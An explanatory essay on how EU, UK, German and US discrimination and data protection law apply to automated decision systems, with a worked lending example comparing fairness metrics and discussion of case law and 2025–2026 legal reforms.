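# Fairness and data protection law for automated decision systems, and the technical choices it shapes

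## What do the law and engineering each mean by fairness and by data protection?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or ranking that someone uses to make one. Banks use these systems to decide who may borrow and at what interest rate, employers use them to sort job applications, and public bodies use them to decide who qualifies for unemployment benefit or housing assistance. Some work without human involvement, while in others an employee makes the final decision. The difference can be smaller than it looks. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) observed in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that staff often lack the time or context to question a computer's recommendation, and that following it spares them some of the responsibility.

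Two bodies of law matter most here. Discrimination law concerns how an organisation treats people and who gets the loan, the job or the benefit. Data protection law concerns how the organisation handles information about people in reaching that result, and it has its own fairness principle, which covers more than equality between groups. Computer scientists usually use "fairness" to mean a statistic calculated from a table of decisions and outcomes, so a system can be fair in one of these senses but not in another.

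### Discrimination law

Discrimination law lists the characteristics on which it forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age and disability. These are called protected attributes, or "protected characteristics" in Britain's main discrimination statute, the Equality Act 2010. Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in the United States, means treating a person less favourably because of a protected attribute, for example by deducting points from every woman's credit score. Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in the United States, means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

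A difference in results between groups can suggest unlawful discrimination but does not prove it, because the difference may be justified. In *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a bank that tests its credit-scoring system and finds that women tend to get lower scores. The ICO says this may still be lawful if the bank can show that the system is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

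*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) treats indirect discrimination as the main concept for applying the law to algorithms, because software can disadvantage a group without receiving the protected attribute as an input. This can happen through a proxy, a variable such as postcode that is correlated with the attribute. If women in some industry more often work part-time, a model that uses working hours to recommend redundancies may select women disproportionately. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2016 case in which Amazon's delivery software left some African American neighbourhoods out of a free-delivery service even though ethnicity was not among its inputs. Deleting the protected attribute from the data, known as "fairness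 through unawareness", does not remove such correlations.

A model can also be biased when its designer is not. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that wrote a program in the 1980s to sort applications by imitating past admission decisions. The people who made those decisions had been biased against women and applicants with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias.

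The list of protected attributes also limits what discrimination law covers. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most discrimination statutes would not apply if a system sorted people into a new class that correlates with no protected attribute and charged that class more. Such pricing could still be quite unfair, for instance if it made poor people poorer.

### Data protection law and its fairness principle

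The EU's main data protection law is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. The UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU, while the United States relies mostly on sector-specific and state privacy laws. The GDPR applies to personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A controller must have a lawful basis for the processing, tell people about it, collect only the data it needs for specified purposes, keep that data accurate and secure, and delete it when it is no longer needed.

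One of these duties, in Article 5(1)(a), is to process personal data "fairly", a word the regulation does not define. In *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023), the ICO interprets fairness to mean that an organisation should handle personal data only in ways that people would reasonably expect, and should not use it in ways that have unjustified adverse effects on them. The duty covers both how the organisation processes data and the results. The ICO's chapter is now under review because of changes to UK law in 2025.

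Scholars had read the principle similarly under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) cites the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who says fairness requires controllers to consider people's interests and reasonable expectations, to act proportionately, and not to press people too hard for their data or exploit a monopoly to get it. It also calls the principle a "safety net" beneath the more specific rules. Processing that follows all those rules will normally be fair, but in rare cases it could still be unfair and therefore unlawful.

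The fairness principle in data protection law applies even when no group is treated worse than another. For example, a lender might buy its applicants' browsing histories and feed them into a credit model without telling anyone. If the consequences fell evenly on men and women and on every ethnic group, there would be little basis for a discrimination claim. The lender would probably still have breached the fairness principle, because it used personal data in a way its applicants had no reason to expect.

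The two bodies of law overlap. In the ICO's view, any use of AI on personal data that leads to unjust discrimination also violates the data protection principle, because the GDPR protects people's rights and freedoms in general, not just their privacy. But the ICO warns that complying with the Equality Act does not guarantee compliance with data protection law, or the reverse, so an organisation has to do both analyses.

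### Sensitive, pseudonymised and anonymous data

Article 9 of the EU's GDPR gives extra protection to special category data, prohibiting its processing unless a listed exception applies. This category covers data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

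This list only partly overlaps with the list of protected attributes. Race, religion and sexual orientation are on both. Sex and age are protected attributes but not special category data, so Article 9 does not apply when a lender tests its system for age bias, but it does when the lender tests for ethnic bias. The ICO notes that disability, pregnancy and gender reassignment may count as special category data where they concern a person's health. A record that someone is in a civil partnership may also count, because until recently only same-sex couples in the UK could enter one.

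The same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. Pseudonymised data are data in which someone has replaced identifiers with codes but kept a way to link the codes back to people. Anonymous data do not relate to any identified or identifiable person, and the GDPR does not apply to them. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that pseudonymised data are not always personal for everyone who holds them. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and had sent some of the comments, in coded form, to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that pseudonymisation may, depending on the circumstances, prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, in which case the data are not personal for that recipient. The Board still had to tell the people who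 commented who would receive their data, because it could identify them when it collected the comments.

The case arose under the parallel regulation for EU institutions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, applies the same reasoning to the GDPR in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the guidelines, an organisation should ask whether data are anonymous from the perspective of each party for whom it intends them to be anonymous. If a hospital sends coded patient records to an independent research institute, which decides for itself what to do with them, the test is whether the institute itself can identify patients. If a retailer hires an agency to analyse customer records on its behalf, the retailer's perspective applies to both, and the records remain personal data in the agency's hands. If a lender sends a coded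 loan file to an outside auditor, the answer would presumably depend largely on whether the auditor works on the lender's instructions.

The guidelines set three technical criteria for anonymity, called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that pass all three are safely anonymous, and data that fail one need further analysis. The guidelines are still a draft, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026. The legal definition of personal data may also change. In July the law firm SKW Schwarz noted in *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026) that EU legislators were still discussing GDPR amendments that affect it.

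### One lending rule and four measures

Engineers have mostly approached fairness by comparing numbers between groups, and a constructed example shows how. A lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. The groups might differ in ethnicity or in sex. The lender's model does not receive the group as an input, and everyone faces the same cut-off score. In group A, 700 applicants would repay a loan. The lender approves 650 people, of whom 585 repay. In group B, 500 applicants would repay. The lender approves 400, of whom 360 repay. Every applicant then falls into one of four cells:

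| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays (true positive, TP) | 585 | 360 |
| Approved, does not repay (false positive, FP) | 65 | 40 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false negative, FN) | 115 | 140 |
| Refused, would not have repaid (true negative, TN) | 235 | 460 |
| All applicants (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Four common measures of fairness each require some quantity from this table to be equal across the groups:

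| Measure | What must be equal | Formula | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | (TP + FP) / N | 65% | 40% | No |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 83.6% | 72% | No |
| Equalised odds | True positive rate and false positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | 83.6% and 21.7% | 72% and 8% | No |
| Predictive parity | Predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 90% | 90% | Yes |

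Demographic parity compares the share of each group that gets a loan, regardless of who would repay. Here the gap is 25 percentage points. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay. The lender refuses 28% of these applicants in group B, against about 16% in group A. Equalised odds also compares approval rates among people who would not repay. Such applicants get a loan more than twice as often in group A as in group B, though it is debatable whether a loan they cannot repay benefits them. Predictive parity reflects the lender's point of view by comparing the chance of repayment among approved applicants, which is nine in ten for both groups.

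The same rule, applied to the same people, is therefore fair by one measure and unfair by three. The lender and a rejected applicant from group B could sincerely disagree about whether it is fair. A similar, well-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a system that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Ramadan and colleagues recount that in 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between groups, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it satisfied predictive parity and was equally accurate overall. The lender could make the same reply, since its rule classifies 82% of the applicants in each group correctly. Better engineering does not generally resolve the disagreement, because when groups differ in their true repayment rates, an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy every measure at once.

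A real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it would have to estimate the 115 and the 140 in the table. It can observe selection rates and predictive values directly, but it can estimate true and false positive rates only with further assumptions. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap of 25 points in selection rates is far too large to be chance, but with 20 in each it could easily be chance. For this reason, Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that auditors should test hypotheses instead of comparing a single number with a fixed threshold, especially for small groups defined by several attributes together.

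Three of the four measures are also only as reliable as the recorded outcome. Repayment is a fairly reliable outcome, but others are less so. Many American hospitals used an algorithm that predicted patients' health-care costs to identify who needed extra care. A 2019 study found that it rated Black patients as less ill than equally sick white patients. An audit that treated costs as the true outcome could have missed the problem entirely.

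These statistics correspond only partly to the legal concepts. Group measures compare results, as the law of indirect discrimination does. Engineers also use individual fairness, which in one version requires the same decision for any two people whose data differ only in the protected attribute. This is closer to the idea behind direct discrimination. But the lender's model passes that test automatically because it never receives the group, and it might still rely on proxies. Ferrara shows that a model can also satisfy demographic parity while treating groups differently, if it favours a group on one variable and penalises it on another so that the effects cancel out. The ICO cautions that algorithmic fairness techniques do not necessarily align with UK discrimination law and may sometimes contradict it.

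### Measuring a disparity takes the data that the law restricts

The finished table of counts above would very likely be anonymous, since nobody could pick out an applicant from totals of this size. But to produce it, someone has to know which group each of 2,000 people belongs to. If the groups are ethnic, that means processing special category data about all of them, or at least a sample. If the groups are men and women, Article 9 does not apply, but the lender still has to justify holding information it does not need to decide on a loan.

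Ramadan and colleagues describe a "legal conundrum" in which EU law prohibits discrimination and requires audits of high-risk AI systems for bias, while the GDPR in most cases forbids collecting the sensitive data that an audit would use. This slightly overstates the conflict, because the law allows such collection under certain conditions. But the conflict is real, and the same people have interests on both sides. The ICO describes the choice as one between collecting more data about a minority, to reduce the errors its members suffer, and not collecting it, because of the risks that holding it would pose to them.

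A lender that chose not to record group membership would know that it had approved 1,050 of 2,000 applicants and that 945 of those approved had repaid. Those totals could result from equal approval rates in the two groups or from rates of 65% and 40%.

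## When does European and British law treat an algorithm's unequal results as discrimination?

Suppose the lender does record group membership and finds the approval rates of 65% and 40%. Whether EU equality law applies to that gap depends on which attribute separates the groups. Four directives, which member states must write into their national law, protect different attributes in different sectors:

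| Directive | Attributes | Sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2000/43/EC (Race Equality Directive) | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, education, social protection, healthcare, goods and services, housing |
| 2000/78/EC | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work and vocational training |
| 2004/113/EC | Sex | Goods and services, except education, media content and advertising |
| 2006/54/EC | Sex | Work, including pay and occupational pensions |

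Ethnic origin has the broadest protection. Religion, disability, age and sexual orientation have the narrowest, so a letting agency whose software ranks disabled or Muslim tenants lower breaches none of the four directives. The European Commission proposed a directive to close this gap in 2008, but member states must agree on it unanimously and have not done so. For consumer loans, however, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive will forbid lenders from 20 November 2026 to discriminate on any ground in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes all these attributes. Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them.

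National law may go further than the directives, and often does. Discrimination based on a combination of attributes is harder to establish under EU law. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice (CJEU) considered an Irish pension scheme that paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. David Parris, a gay lecturer, turned 60 before Irish law recognised civil partnerships. The court found no discrimination on the basis of either age or sexual orientation, and refused to recognise a separate category of discrimination combining the two. An auditor who finds a disparity only among, say, older women may therefore have trouble showing that it counts as discrimination under EU law.

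### The test for indirect discrimination

If a lender's model produces unequal results for different ethnic groups but never receives ethnicity as an input, a court would probably start with indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive defines this as an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that would put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary. This definition applies whatever the lender intended, and the other directives use much the same words.

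The neutral practice here is the model and its cut-off score, which the lender applies to everyone. A claimant could also challenge a single input, such as postcode.

The next step is to choose whom to compare. The leading case is the CJEU's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). An electricity company had mounted its meters on pylons, six to seven metres up, in a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, but at 1.70 metres in other districts. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, complained that she could not read her meter to check bills she thought were too high. The court treated all the company's customers in the town as comparable. By analogy, the lender's comparison group would be everyone who applied. The lender might prefer to compare only applicants who would have repaid, because this shrinks the gap in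 approvals from 25 points to about 12.

The CJEU has never fixed how large a disadvantage has to be. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), it considered a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, so the women's rate was 89% of the men's. The court thought this gap seemed too small, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. It also told national courts to check that the figures covered enough people and did not reflect chance. In *CHEZ*, it held that a "particular disadvantage" need not be serious or obvious, as long as it falls particularly on people of a given origin. In the lending example, group B's approval rate is 62% of group A's, with 1,000 applicants in each group, and a court would be very unlikely to find that insufficient.

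In ethnicity cases, courts also have to decide who counts as a group. *Jyske Finans* (2017) concerned a Danish company that asked a car-loan customer for extra identification because he was born in Bosnia, although he was a Danish citizen. The CJEU found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, because country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin and the rule affected everyone born outside certain countries, not one particular ethnic group. The court has since taken a broader view. *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), its press release on the *Slagelse* judgment, concerns a Danish law under which landlords end public housing leases in deprived areas where more than half the residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". The court said that the disadvantage need not affect only one ethnic origin. This matters for algorithms because a credit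 model could easily disadvantage several minorities at once.

If the claimant gets this far, the organisation has to justify the practice. Avoiding bad debts is surely a legitimate aim, but the lender would also have to show that its score is an appropriate means, which requires at least that low scorers really do default more often. Accuracy may not be enough if the choice of what to predict is questionable. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an employer that trains a model to find workers who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, and so arrive late more often, the model will disadvantage them even when they do the job better. The employer would have to justify treating punctuality as the measure of a good worker, as well as show that the model predicts it accurately.

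Means are necessary only if no less harmful method would serve the aim as well. In *CHEZ* the company said it had raised the meters to stop tampering and illegal connections. It called the abuse common knowledge and withdrew its request for an expert report. The Bulgarian court noted that newer meters could be read remotely and could detect tampering. The CJEU's press release, *L’installation de compteurs électriques à une hauteur inaccessible* (2015), describes the practice as apparently disproportionate even if the company could prove the abuse, although the final decision was for the Bulgarian court. It also matters whether a measure pursues its aim consistently. In *Slagelse* the CJEU asked the Danish court to examine whether the law really pursued social cohesion, given that it spared equally deprived areas with fewer immigrants.

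A lender would presumably have to test whether dropping the postcode, or adding better income data, would narrow the gap without increasing defaults. The court has not said how much accuracy or money an organisation must give up to narrow such a gap.

### Who has to prove what

A rejected applicant rarely knows the approval rates for whole groups. The directives therefore ease the burden of proof. The claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the organisation then has to prove that it did not discriminate. Statistics can supply those facts but are not essential. In *CHEZ*, nobody had figures for the district's Roma population. The Bulgarian court relied on the district's reputation as the town's largest Roma district, and on the parties' agreement that the company mounted electricity meters high on pylons only in Roma districts.

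Older judgments on opaque decisions may help claimants challenge algorithmic ones. In *Danfoss* (1989), men at a Danish company earned 6.85% more than women on average, and employees could not tell how the company calculated their pay supplements. The CJEU held that where a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), the court said that a claimant need not produce specific statistics about the affected workers if she cannot get them or can get them only with difficulty.

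In *Meister* (2012), a company had twice rejected a Russian-born software developer without an interview and would not tell her whom it had hired. The EU Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts pointing to discrimination. An organisation that keeps its model entirely secret therefore risks having that secrecy count against it, but only if an applicant sues.

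### Can a proxy make an algorithm directly discriminatory?

The lender can try to justify its practice if it is indirect discrimination, but usually not if it is direct. The directives allow only specific exceptions for direct discrimination, such as a genuine requirement of the job, and age is the only ground on which they give member states wide room to permit justified differences. Accurate prediction does not excuse direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the CJEU struck down an exception that had let insurers base premiums on sex. How a court classifies the use of a close proxy for ethnicity therefore usually determines whether the lender can try to justify it.

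The company in *CHEZ* treated customers differently by district, not by their own ethnicity. The CJEU nevertheless held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents, even though some residents were not Roma. Simon Cox, who represented Nikolova, explains that the ban protects anyone who suffers because of ethnic origin, whatever their own (Cox, 2015). The CJEU left the Bulgarian court to decide what the company's reasons were, and told it to consider indirect discrimination if it found none relating to ethnic origin. Commentators disagreed about how far the ruling went. A review by an employment law service, Legal Island's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria (Judgment) [2015]*, found the court's signals on direct discrimination contradictory.

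In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that some algorithmic bias is direct discrimination, although most lawyers had treated it as indirect. They say that treating it all as indirect gives organisations a defence they should not have.

One part of the argument concerns criteria that are inseparable from a protected attribute. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people of pension age swim free. The British pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James, at 61, paid while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council had only wanted to help pensioners. A criterion can also discriminate directly without affecting every member of the group. The CJEU held in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire someone because she is pregnant is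 direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. Reuters reported in 2018 that an experimental Amazon recruiting tool had marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Nearly everyone who lost points for this was a woman, although most women had not attended those colleges.

British courts accept that a manager can discriminate directly without knowing it, if race or sex influences the decision. Adams-Prassl and colleagues also argue that this bias can persist in software trained on such decisions. The British medical school whose software reproduced its past admissions decisions seems to be an example.

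The usual argument against treating proxies as direct discrimination is that most are only correlated with the protected attribute. If 80% of the people in a postcode belong to a minority, a rule against that postcode also harms the other 20% and spares members of the minority who live elsewhere. The UK Supreme Court required a close match between criterion and attribute in *Lee v Ashers* (2018). A bakery had refused to ice a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage, and the court found no direct discrimination by sexual orientation because people of every orientation support gay marriage. Critics can also point out that the decision in *CHEZ* depended on the company's reasons, whereas a credit model gives weight to a postcode because it predicted repayment in past data, and possibly nobody at the bank ever thought about who lives there. If using any strong correlate counted as direct discrimination,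 a lender would also have to drop variables that it could show to be necessary.

These replies work fairly well for a postcode in a lending model trained on actual repayments, but less well where the proxy is nearly exact or the training labels are the decisions of prejudiced people. *Slagelse* helps both sides without settling the dispute. The CJEU repeated that nationality or country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, which makes an exact proxy for ethnicity hard to find. It also said that a criterion covering several ethnic origins can still be "directly or inseparably linked" to ethnicity, and that preparatory documents can help to prove this. For a developer, the equivalent documents would be notes explaining why the team chose a variable, and a memo recommending postcode because it "picks up migrants" would be very damaging.

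### The Equality Act and the *Bridges* judgment

Britain's Equality Act 2010 has fewer gaps than the EU directives. It protects nine attributes, most of them in work, services, housing, education and public functions, though financial firms may use age if they assess risk from relevant and reliable information. Its test for indirect discrimination closely resembles the EU one. Since 2024 the Act has protected people who suffer the same disadvantage as a protected group without belonging to it, which preserves part of *CHEZ* in British law after Brexit.

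*Essop v Home Office* (2017) may be the most useful British precedent for someone challenging an opaque model. Civil servants had to pass a skills test to be eligible for promotion. The pass rate of black and minority ethnic candidates was about 40% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court rejected the Home Office's argument that the claimants had to explain the difference. They had to show only that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves. An applicant who can prove that a scoring system disadvantages her group should therefore not have to explain how the model works.

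Public bodies are also subject to the public sector equality duty. Section 149 of the Act requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. Because the duty concerns process, a council can breach it by failing to look into these issues, even if it hasn't discriminated against anyone. Banks are not normally subject to the duty.

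The Court of Appeal applied the public sector equality duty to software in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged the force's use of live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The court found that the police had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software did not have an unacceptable bias by race or sex. It did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges understood this, but said that it did not release the force from the duty, which it could not delegate. They also said it was not enough for an officer to check each match before anyone acted on it, because people also misidentify faces.

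The police had some figures on the people the system had wrongly matched. But to protect privacy, the system deleted everyone else's data almost immediately, so nobody knew the ethnic or sex makeup of everyone it had scanned. The court said the force could not check for bias without those totals. A public body that buys a scoring tool would be wise to agree on access to test results before signing the contract, and to plan how it will get the total number of people scored in each group.

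### Criticism, and the German reform

*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* argues that these rules may not work well in practice. If a bank's website refuses a woman a loan, she sees neither the reason nor the refusal rate for other women, and the bank may not know that rate either. In one experiment, researchers created simulated web users and found that Google showed a coaching agency's advertisements for highly paid jobs more often to "men" than to "women", but they could not establish why. The justification test is also open-ended, so an organisation may not know in advance whether its practice is lawful.

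Better proof would not help people if a model disadvantages them through a pattern that matches no attribute listed in the law. One possible remedy is an open list, like the one in Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which already prohibits discrimination on grounds that include "other status". However, Article 14 covers only the enjoyment of the Convention's own rights. Zuiderveen Borgesius prefers rules for particular sectors, because the values at stake in sectors such as insurance and policing are too different for a single law on AI.

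Germany debated these problems for much of 2026. Its General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) of 2006 implements the four directives. In June the federal government proposed a bill to amend the act, the *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2026). The bill would extend the deadline for claims from two months to four, widen the ban on sex discrimination in contracts and create a conciliation body. Its proposed provisions do not mention algorithms. In a submission, the German civil rights organisation GFF (2026) complained that the draft showed no initiative beyond the changes that EU directives require.

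The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, asked for a definition of algorithmic discrimination and perhaps for rules that would make it easier to prove. In its reply, the Bundesregierung (2026) shared the aim but saw no need to act yet. It said the AGG is technology-neutral and prohibits unjustified disadvantage whether a person or an AI system causes it. It conceded that victims usually do not know how a system works. But in comparable cases German courts already expect the better-informed party to explain itself, and the government wanted to see whether they would do the same in cases involving algorithms.

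The Greens largely agree with the government about what the law covers. In their parliamentary motion *Gleiche Rechte für alle*, Tesfaiesus, Slawik and colleagues (2026) accept that the definition of indirect discrimination can already include algorithms, though they want the Act to say so. Their larger demands, on evidence and enforcement, include mandatory audits, a right to learn which data and factors influenced a decision, and a right for associations to sue without an individual victim. They would also state in the Act that statistics can be enough to shift the burden of proof, and extend the Act to state benefits, which it covers only incompletely.

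The government's answer seems adequate for a person who already suspects an algorithm and can afford to sue, but it does little for people who never find out. Stein (2026), in *Diskriminierungsschutz im Arbeitsverhältnis ist eine Machtfrage*, makes a similar complaint about employees in general, arguing that a longer deadline doesn't address the core of the enforcement problem.

The Bundestag's legal affairs committee held a public hearing on the bill on 5 October (von Stosch 2026, *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz*). The bill was still a draft on 11 November, when Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) criticised it in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* for ignoring algorithms. They describe a Black delivery rider who lost access to his work account because a facial identity check did not recognise him. Under the bill, a rider in his position would have four months to make a claim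 and could go to the conciliation body free of charge. The conciliator could ask the company for documents about the software but, as the Bundesrat pointed out, could not force it to hand them over.

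## When does United States law treat an algorithm's unequal results as discrimination?

Like European law, American law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination, which it calls disparate treatment and disparate impact. But its statutes don't share a single definition of disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing and mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers all kinds of lending. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers programmes that receive federal money, which include most hospitals and state benefits agencies. Courts have had to decide for each statute whether unequal results can be unlawful without intent to discriminate. Since April 2025 the federal government has argued that they mostly cannot.

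### Disparate treatment and proxies

Title VII forbids an employer to discriminate against anyone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer whose software deducts points from women plainly discriminates because of sex, even if the deduction makes the software's predictions more accurate. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to make larger pension contributions than men because women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court held this unlawful although the statistic was true, since many individual women do not outlive the average man.

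Proxies are harder to challenge in the United States than in Europe. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a state law that gave military veterans preference for civil service jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, but the court found no intentional sex discrimination, because the legislature had adopted the rule in spite of its effect on women, not because of it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts reason similarly about intent under the statutes. A lender that uses postcode to keep out Black applicants commits disparate treatment, but one whose model gives weight to postcode because it predicted default probably does not, even if the lender knows the racial makeup of each postcode.

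### *Griggs* and the three-step test

Disparate impact covers some of the cases that this leaves out. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A North Carolina power company had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. It then began to require a high school diploma or passing scores on general intelligence tests for the better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, but only 12% of Black men had. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the rule continued to do the same jobs satisfactorily. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the requirements were still unlawful, because they excluded Black workers and the company could not show that they were related to job performance.

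The court made such claims harder in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most of the unskilled workers were not white and most of the better-paid ones were. The court said that this comparison was not enough, and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the imbalance. It also left them with the burden of proving that the practice lacked a business justification. Congress reversed the ruling on that burden in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. A claim now has three steps:

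1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer as well with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

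If a retailer uses a model to rank applicants for warehouse jobs and the model selects few women, a claimant might not be able to tell which of several hundred inputs is responsible. The 1991 amendment lets a court treat the decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. The retailer would then have to show that the model's scores are related to performance in the warehouse. If it did, the claimant might propose a version that ignores gaps in employment, which are more common among mothers.

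American law differs most from the European test at this last step. In Europe the organisation has to prove that its means are necessary, which includes showing that less harmful methods would not be enough, whereas in the United States the claimant has to find the less discriminatory alternative. To do that for an algorithm, the claimant usually has to get the model and its data through a court order and pay an expert to build a competing version.

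### The four-fifths rule

Title VII does not specify how large a disparity has to be. The best-known benchmark is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the guidelines with three other federal agencies in 1978. Under the rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact.

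The four-fifths rule was written for employment, but the earlier lending example can illustrate it. The lender approves 65% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.62, which is well below 0.8. To reach 0.8, it would have to approve 52% of group B, or 120 more people.

The ratio takes no account of sample size, so courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. The Supreme Court suggested in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) that chance becomes an unlikely explanation once a difference exceeds two or three standard deviations. The two tests can disagree:

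| Selection rates | Applicants in each group | Ratio | Below four-fifths? | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% and 40% | 1,000 | 0.62 | Yes | 11.2 |
| 65% and 40% | 20 | 0.62 | Yes | 1.6 |
| 3% and 2% | 1,000 | 0.67 | Yes | 1.4 |
| 50% and 48% | 10,000 | 0.96 | No | 2.8 |

A ratio below 0.8 therefore gets the claimant through the first step at most, and the employer can still justify the practice. A practice with a ratio above 0.8 can still be unlawful because, under the guidelines, smaller differences can also count if they are significant in both statistical and practical terms.

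The result also depends on which applicants one compares. Among applicants who would repay, the ratio is 0.86, which passes. *Wards Cove* gives this approach some support, because the court wanted comparisons with people qualified for the job. However, the lender could only estimate that ratio.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules and the attorney general to begin repealing those under Title VI. According to the Justice Department, the order rejects the doctrine to the extent that it creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. Agencies cut back enforcement before most of the rules were repealed. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining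 them for disparate impact, and in September the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that relied on disparate impact alone.

The Justice Department repealed its disparate impact regulations under Title VI in December 2025, reasoning that the statute forbids only intentional discrimination. Other departments followed in 2026. In June, Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported the Transportation Department's repeal, and in July, ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) covered a similar decision about schools. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers the Department of Health and Human Services' final rule on disparate impact.

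These repeals probably matter more than the others. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate impact regulations, so only the agencies could enforce them. If a hospital with federal health funding now uses software that rates Black patients as less ill than they are, and nobody intended this, neither the patients nor the health department can challenge it as disparate impact under Title VI.

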